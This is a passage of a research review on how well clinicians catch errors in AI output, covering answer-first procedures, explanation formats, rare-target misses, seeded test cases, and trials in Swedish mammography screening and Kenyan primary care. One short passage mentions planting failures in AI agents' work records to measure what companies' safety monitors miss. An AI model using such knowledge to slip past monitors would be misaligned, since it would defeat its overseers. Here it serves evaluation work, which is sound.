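| Cusacovich and colleagues | 36% (51 of 140 consultations), none of it planted | Doctors who could not see the suggestion |

In Taylor and colleagues' hospital pilot, only about one graded note in twenty contained a serious error. Reviewers have less reason to object when errors are rare, so they may catch an even smaller share at work than in the laboratory. But missing a planted error harms no patient, and doctors might check more carefully when their own patient could be harmed and they could be sued. We can't tell from the experiments alone which of these differences matters more.

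Evidence from real work is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. About 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The acceptance rate was lower than in most of the experiments above, perhaps because a heart tracing is quick to check. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few AI-drafted replies, and nearly all of the drafts needed edits before sending. These clinicians seem more careful than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study, though editing the drafts doesn't prove that they caught the errors.

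*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied from the chatbot in a trial with real patients. An automated classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's content directly. But the notes would also be hard to distinguish if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in its output.

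The usual measures may also be too narrow. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies of clinical AI focus on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, and so often fail to capture when the AI is useful. For example, a suggestion that a doctor rightly rejects might still prompt a useful question to the patient, but a measure of how often doctors follow the AI's advice would not record that benefit.

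Most of the experiments are also short. A radiologist may trust the AI more, or ignore it more, after 5,000 suggestions than after 50. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change. They recommend giving different people the AI at different times and later withdrawing it from some of them. Researchers can then measure the effect of habit by comparing long-time users with first-time users, and can check whether using the AI has changed people's own skill by comparing those who have just lost it with those who never had it. Bainbridge had the same concern about the skill of operators who only monitor.

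## Experiments on the review procedure: order, explanations and test cases

The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the flawed drafts under the ordinary procedure of reading and editing the AI's draft. A product team can change that procedure by asking for the reviewer's own answer first, changing how the AI's output is explained, withholding advice from the patient until a physician has approved it, or planting known errors to keep reviewers alert. So far, no design has repeatedly made professionals catch more of an AI's errors in experiments by independent teams. The best-replicated finding in this area is that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

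### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes reviewers think before they accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, a common version is to have reviewers record their own answer, then see the AI's and decide whether to change theirs. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it.

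The main early support comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

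When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show any advantage of answering first over a 30-second wait.

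Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the suggestion was correct fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes the same drawback, that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions too.

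This trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. At these rates, forcing gains 19 right answers for every hundred wrong suggestions and loses five for every hundred correct ones, so it breaks even when about 21% of suggestions are wrong. If only 4% are wrong, as in the residual-error example, it gains less than one right answer per hundred cases and loses nearly five. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, and a missed error may do far more harm than a needless change, but a team can't assume that forcing only adds time.

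Forcing may not help everyone equally either. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. Participants handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a team that chooses a review screen by user satisfaction may choose a worse one.

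Later experiments with other kinds of forcing have been less encouraging. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation to make them think about the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people on a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A warning at the right moment cut the share of choices that followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers could no longer detect a benefit over no warning, though with only 30 people in each group they could have missed a small one. They also cite a 2026 experiment on mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to correct for a biased AI.

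### Physicians and a failing AI

Much of this evidence comes from lay people doing unfamiliar tasks. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the answer-first order on 48 people with medical training: 18 final-year students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, which they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half listened and recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then listen again and change their answer.

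The researchers edited the AI's answers to simulate a malfunction. The AI was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance overall. In the last block, people who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

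These people could still classify the sounds. Their first answers, recorded before they saw the AI's advice, did not get significantly worse from block to block, even when the pictures were mismatched. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Forming an independent judgement first was evidently not enough to prevent these errors, because people gave up that judgement after seeing the advice.

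Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Confidence in the first answers fell faster than trust in the AI, even though those answers were not getting worse. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Answering first may have added to the self-doubt, because people saw each disagreement just after committing to an answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

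The experiment gives stronger evidence that answering first doesn't help than that it does harm. The two groups' results followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p of about 0.09 for the last block alone. In that block, the AI was always wrong and the pictures were also mismatched, so either could have caused the gap between the groups. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, and few AI systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower or less complete failure would probably be harder to notice, though, and doctors at work have more to distract them.

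The first answers could still help the product team. Suppose they are right 80% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. They would differ from the AI's answers on 26% of sounds in the first block, 44% in the second, 50% in the third and 80% in the last. A team that plotted this disagreement rate would see the failure that most participants didn't report. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes conditions for effective human review of AI-built software, includes the disagreement rate among its indicators. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers, who can follow many cases at once, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

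### Two orders with a good AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with an AI that was usually right. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI could also compare the two opinions side by side and comment on where they agreed and differed.

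Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI. The three-point difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first also took longer, by 92 seconds per case (about 15%) after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

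The AI alone averaged 87%. With advice that good, physicians score better if they simply accept more of it, so the trial is better evidence of how they take up good advice than of how they reject bad advice. The answer-first group's results do give some idea of the harm, because the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, though it rose in 52.

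The trial also found that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in the group where physicians answered first, its prompt already contained their answers. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases from that group, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases where the AI went first. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answers did not always work. A physician who sees such a list may take it as independent confirmation, even though it partly repeats their own answers. A product can avoid this by generating the AI's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the physician has finished.

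Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, in which physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4 on the same set of cases. However, 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

Patients may have their own reasons to prefer that doctors form a view before seeing the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were averse to diagnostic AI, but the aversion disappeared when the physician formed a view first. Some thought this order would protect the decision from AI errors. Schlicker and colleagues' results give little support to that belief, so a clinic that advertises the procedure could gain trust without improving its review.

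There is little case for requiring experts to answer before they see each draft as a way to catch errors. But the reasons for having them decide a random share of cases unaided still hold.

### Reasons, lists and evidence

Reviewers might reject more errors if they could see how the AI reached its answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. On that view, an explanation is useful when it makes an error easier to find. An explanation that merely sounds convincing could make errors harder to find.

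*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists that compared formats for AI output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the diagnosis in their own words. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in.

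| What the radiologists saw | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong first diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

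*The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.*

The last column gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw almost no explanation. They also had the most accurate AI, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning changed some of its answers. At least some of the gain could therefore have come from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness did favour it, so it is still an open question whether the reasoning itself helps.

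More surprisingly, the group given a list was the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI was wrong about seven of the 20 cases in this format and only four or five in the others, and the extra cases may have been particularly misleading. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a list of alternatives makes reviewers more critical.

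A more radical option is to show the evidence and withhold the conclusion. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, this kind of display, which they call hypothesis-driven, did not lower people's threshold for saying that a theme was present, but recommendations did. The threshold, c, was 0.19 lower than without AI when people saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower when they also saw an explanation. It was 0.21 lower when people saw a recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations.

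Thresholds were also lower in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten for people who saw a bare or explained recommendation, but not for the groups without one. A team that tests a new screen for only an afternoon could therefore underestimate how much it influences reviewers. However, the hypothesis-driven display didn't make people more accurate, and it would be hard to apply to an AI that writes drafts, since a draft discharge letter is already a recommendation. The team could at least show the source documents before the draft, but nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

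### Keeping advice from the patient until a physician approves it

g-AMIE, a research system from Google, is built around a different rule: the AI may interview the patient but may not give advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works. The AI asks about symptoms and medical history by text. A second component checks each message before it goes out and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. When the AI has enough information, it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

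A physician reviews all this later, in an interface that the team designed with ten outpatient physicians. The interview transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios to test the system. Each scenario was run three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a newly qualified primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were forbidden to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing who had written them, and a third group of physicians graded the notes before and after the edits.

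g-AMIE kept to the rule in 90% of scenarios, compared with 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72% for the physicians. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, against 63% and 53% for those two groups. Reviewers approved its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93%. The human figures probably understate what these clinicians can do, since they had no training in text interviews or in holding back advice.

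The physicians' review added much less. Their edits improved the appropriateness of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Their edits to the human groups' notes tended to help. The graders also thought that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE scenarios. These results resemble those of the experiments in which a good AI did better alone than with a person.

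Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. Reviewers had no specific training for the task and couldn't ask the patient questions. They may also have understood the note's purpose differently from the graders, because some reviewers edited with billing or the next doctor in mind. In their edits, reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had invented, but the scores for diagnostic quality may not reflect those corrections. In one g-AMIE note, the AI had overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer with the transcript on the screen might catch that kind of error.

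Review took about 60% as much physician time as a full text consultation took in an earlier study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on human-written ones, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. In interviews, they said that reviewing and editing took considerable effort. The trial did not test a procedure in which each approval takes only a minute or two.

All of the researchers work for Google's parent company, and the patients were actors, so the results need repeating in a clinic. Regardless of how well physicians review, the design has them do it while the decision can still be reversed, because no diagnosis or plan should reach the patient before a person has acted. But the physician sees the AI's diagnosis and plan as soon as the case opens, so the design does nothing to prevent anchoring.

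### Why people miss rare errors

Errors should be much rarer in a finished product than in these experiments, and rarity makes them harder to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

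The main reason seems to be that people learn from experience how long to keep searching. After dozens of pictures without a tool, they give up sooner, often before they would have found it. This can happen even if they aren't bored or careless, because a quick "no" is nearly always right.

Experts also miss more cases when the cases they are looking for are rare. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported that they had added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A hospital that relied on a laboratory figure like the second would expect fewer than half as many misses as occurred in practice.

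Reading a draft differs from searching a picture because a reviewer can work through a list, such as comparing each dose with the chart, and stop at the end of it. A reviewer who just reads for anything that looks wrong is in much the same position as the people looking for tools, and will probably read faster after a few hundred good drafts. A fixed set of items to check might therefore protect against the effect, although that too needs testing with AI drafts.

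### Seeded test cases

Airports have dealt with rare targets by adding artificial ones. Software known as threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software then tells them if it was a test. It also tells them when they have missed a test image. Screeners get regular practice and feedback on objects they might otherwise never see, and their employer gets a record of how many they detect.

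The equivalent for an expert-facing product is a seeded test case, which is a draft with a known error placed in the reviewer's normal queue. No published trial appears to have used such cases with professionals who review AI output in their ordinary work. Biro and colleagues planted errors, but in a study session where the doctors' replies were not sent to anyone.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking over time the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, and comparing how often they override the AI with how often it is known to be wrong. If the AI makes errors and a reviewer never overrides it, the review exists in name only. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, has already planted failures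 in records of AI agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss, and human reviewers could be tested the same way.

A team that wants to use seeded drafts should first decide whether it aims to measure attention or improve it, because the two aims require very different numbers of them. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 drafts a day and 1% of them are wrong. Adding one seeded draft a day gives 20 in a working month. If the reviewer catches eight, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, which is far too wide a range to judge an individual. If ten reviewers catch 80 of 200 between them, the range is about 33–47%, which is narrow enough for the team to judge whether its safety case is realistic.

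However, one seeded draft a day raises the share of wrong drafts only from 1% to about 3%. Raising it to 10% would take five seeded drafts for every 50 real ones, or about a tenth of the reviewer's workload. It is unknown whether 10% would be enough to keep people reading carefully. For a product whose errors can kill, it might be worth funding a trial to find out.

Seeding is also riskier in a clinic than in an airport. A missed test at the airport is harmless, since the bag never contained a gun. If a reviewer approves a planted wrong dose in a real patient's draft, the patient could receive that dose. The software therefore has to stop every seeded draft on approval, tell the reviewer about the error and supply the correct version. Using altered copies of closed cases is safer, if nothing can be sent from them and reviewers can't recognise them as old. Urgent cases should probably be exempt,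 because a test would delay the patient's care.

The planted errors should come from mistakes the AI has actually made, preferably ones that reviewers have missed before. If they are more obvious than real errors, the measured catch rate will be too high. Managers could also spoil the test by using it to rank or discipline reviewers, because a reviewer who fears missing a planted error may object to more drafts, including correct ones. The team should therefore also include some drafts it knows to be correct, and report needless objections alongside the errors caught.

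## Trials in working practice: breast screening in Sweden and primary care in Kenya

In most of the experiments so far, nobody was harmed when a doctor missed an error. Two large projects have tested AI with clinicians treating real patients, whom they then followed. In a Swedish breast screening trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In a chain of clinics around Nairobi, a language model checked clinicians' records during patient visits and alerted them to possible mistakes.

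### One reader or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and in nearly all of them the radiologists find no cancer. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), this double reading found cancer in about one woman in 200. The trial tested whether a second reading could be limited to the women whom an AI system rated most likely to have cancer. It ran within Sweden's national screening programme and randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

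In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Readers in both groups could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Mammograms that the software failed to score went through the ordinary double reading.

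Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score when they opened a case. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the mammogram without the marks. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of women as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall them for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with recall and reading counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and counts of later cancers from *AI support in breast cancer screening* (Lund University).

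| | AI group | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

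Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. The saving is about 970 hours if radiologists read 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. Nobody measured the actual time, and a reading with AI marks may take longer than one without.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because a cancer that readers miss often causes symptoms before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer. That difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more), but the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

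The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. The two groups were almost the same size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were diagnosed in the AI group, at screening or afterwards, and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have appeared later, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

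### Why the Swedish rule worked

Two radiologists would have read high-risk women's mammograms in either group, so an extra reader doesn't explain the additional cancers detected. The rule removed the second reader for about 92% of women, which explains the saved work but not the additional cancers.

Removing those readers did little harm because the AI's score separated women likely to have cancer from the rest well. Lång and colleagues analysed the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The 7.2% with a score of 10 had 85.2% of the cancers that screening detected, with one cancer for every 14 women at that score. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists had to read about 5,000 mammograms to find one cancer, so a second reader would have added almost nothing.

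The 85% figure overstates escalation recall because it leaves out cancers that were missed at screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same software gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. If that also held in MASAI, the second reader saw about 77% of all the cancers. A newer version of the software may not escalate more interval cancers. In Norwegian data from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers that did so stayed at about 45%. A team that measured only screen-detected cancers would overestimate how much the update had improved its escalation rule.

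Even 77% recall is high for a rule that sent only 7% of mammograms to a second reader. The language model in Shen's experiment would have had to escalate more than half its questions to reach a slightly lower recall. Under the Swedish rule, a radiologist still read every mammogram that wasn't escalated, a safeguard the residual-error example lacked. A product team that copies the rule with a weaker score, or with no reader for the remaining cases, shouldn't expect similar results.

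The radiologists must have found the additional cancers because of the information they had. Lång and colleagues wanted the risk score to bias them. A radiologist who knows that one woman in 14 has cancer should search for longer and recall on weaker evidence, while one reading low-risk mammograms should be more reluctant to recall. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The trial made cancer more common in one worklist, and the radiologists were told this. The marks then drew their attention to spots they might have overlooked.

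Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, but they detected a larger share of cancers with AI. In signal detection terms, d′ for the whole procedure was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so using AI did more than lower the readers' threshold.

The trial tested the score, the marks and the recall instruction as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that added AI in other ways and found 4–5% more cancers, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that giving radiologists the AI's information while they are reading may help, but the studies also used different software.

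Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged as extra high risk. Recalling all of them would have brought about 400 more women back for tests. Most of those extra recalls would probably have been false alarms, since the radiologists presumably recalled the more suspicious cases, but some of the flags they rejected may have been real cancers.

This result is much better than that of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggested score was wrong. One difference is that Dratsch's supposed AI gave the exact answer the radiologist had to enter, while Transpara gave a level of risk and a place to look. The Swedish readers were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone.

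The radiologists also got feedback, because the tests on each recalled woman showed whether she had cancer. The AI group had 20% more detected cancers among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, though a change of that size could also be due to chance. The feedback is also incomplete, because a radiologist who wrongly clears a woman may not find out for two years, if ever.

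All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. A clinic with less experienced readers would need its own trial before removing the second reader.

### AI Consult: from a button to a background check

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training, see most of the patients, often with no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order in an expert-facing product. The clinician decides first, the AI checks for mistakes, and the clinician then accepts or dismisses what it flags.

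*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used version 1 of the tool, introduced in February 2024, in about 60% of visits. They had to click a button and choose which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited uptake to clinicians having to ask for help and interrupt the consultation. Another weakness of a tool that works on request is that a clinician who has overlooked something has no particular reason to ask.

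Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the early rollout. It gave 64 of the AI's responses the top rating, 21 the second-highest and 14 a neutral rating. One record contained too little information to judge. The team found no harmful advice in the other 99 cases, but by the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice could still be up to about 3%.

A larger review was less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of 99 clean cases in the audit would have been about one in 3,000. Unless the advice had become much worse in the meantime, the two groups of reviewers must have judged harm differently. The physicians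 also judged that the guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of encounters, so most of the harmful recommendations came from those encounters. A team that checked only whether the AI followed guidelines would have missed them.

In 62% of the encounters, clinicians changed nothing in the record after seeing the AI's response. Penda's reviewers had noticed the same habit and had seen clinicians ignore correct, usable advice.

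### Reaching the clinician before the decision reaches the patient

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. A green tick means the AI found no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical concern and produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

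In one case OpenAI describes, a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged that the patient's blood test also showed anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

The hardest design question was when to run the check. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. A check that ran too early had too little information to be useful. After several attempts, the team set the check to run whenever the clinician finished an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and moved to another. The clinician could then correct a prescription before telling the patient about it.

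This only worked if the response came quickly and the clinician typed during the visit. The team watched clinicians at work and found that responses had slowed badly because so many people were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The green tick stopped clinicians from sitting and waiting in case an alert was coming.

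The team set the threshold for red by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples. It made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too drastically, so the team relaxed that rule. It also had to stop alerts about tests the clinics could not perform and about missing blood pressure readings for children, because Penda does not routinely take them.

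A software fault could make one red pop-up alert lead to another. If an alert appeared while a clinician was typing in another field, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as a sign that the clinician had finished typing. It then checked the half-written entry, which could produce another red alert. The team found the fault in testing and changed what triggered the check.

Even after this work, red alerts were common. At the start of the 2025 study, the first check of at least one part of the record produced a red alert in about 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool. A clinician who sees five or six patients an hour would have two or three such visits an hour, which is a lot for a signal reserved for critical problems.

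### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues tested version 2 between January and April 2025 in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded records from 5,666 of the visits.

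In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than clinicians without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. By the panel's standards, roughly half the patients still received flawed treatment when the clinician had the tool.

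Those standards were hard to apply consistently. When two physicians graded the same record, they showed low agreement on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Since the graders didn't know which group they were grading, this disagreement shouldn't have favoured the tool. A more serious concern is that the graders saw only the records. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, and a fuller note can earn a better grade even if the patient gets the same care. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

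The tool made little difference until clinicians started acting on its alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where at least one part of the record still had a red response at the final check. At first this share was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Managers and respected colleagues then coached clinicians, discussed real cases with them and showed each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower in the main period. Coaching probably helped, but engineers had also been fixing the tool, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

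A target like this can encourage clinicians to satisfy the software. They can clear a red alert by changing what they write, and the study gives no direct way to tell whether the decision improved or only its wording. When two language models graded the same kind of records, their grades showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (about 19–22%) than the physicians' grades did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may have arisen because a language model was also checking the clinicians' notes as they wrote them.

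The colours were informative about most kinds of error. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final response on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. Because about a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error, according to the panel, a clinician who takes green as approval could stop checking too soon. Error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour.

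A death in the silent group also shows how serious the ethical problem of silent deployment can be. The patient was a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the heart and lungs needed closer examination, but the clinician could not see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not appear reliably at that early stage. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

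### Why the trial's two figures point in different directions

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether better records led to better care. Their trial at Penda's 16 clinics enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomised the 103 clinical officers who treated them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

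Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

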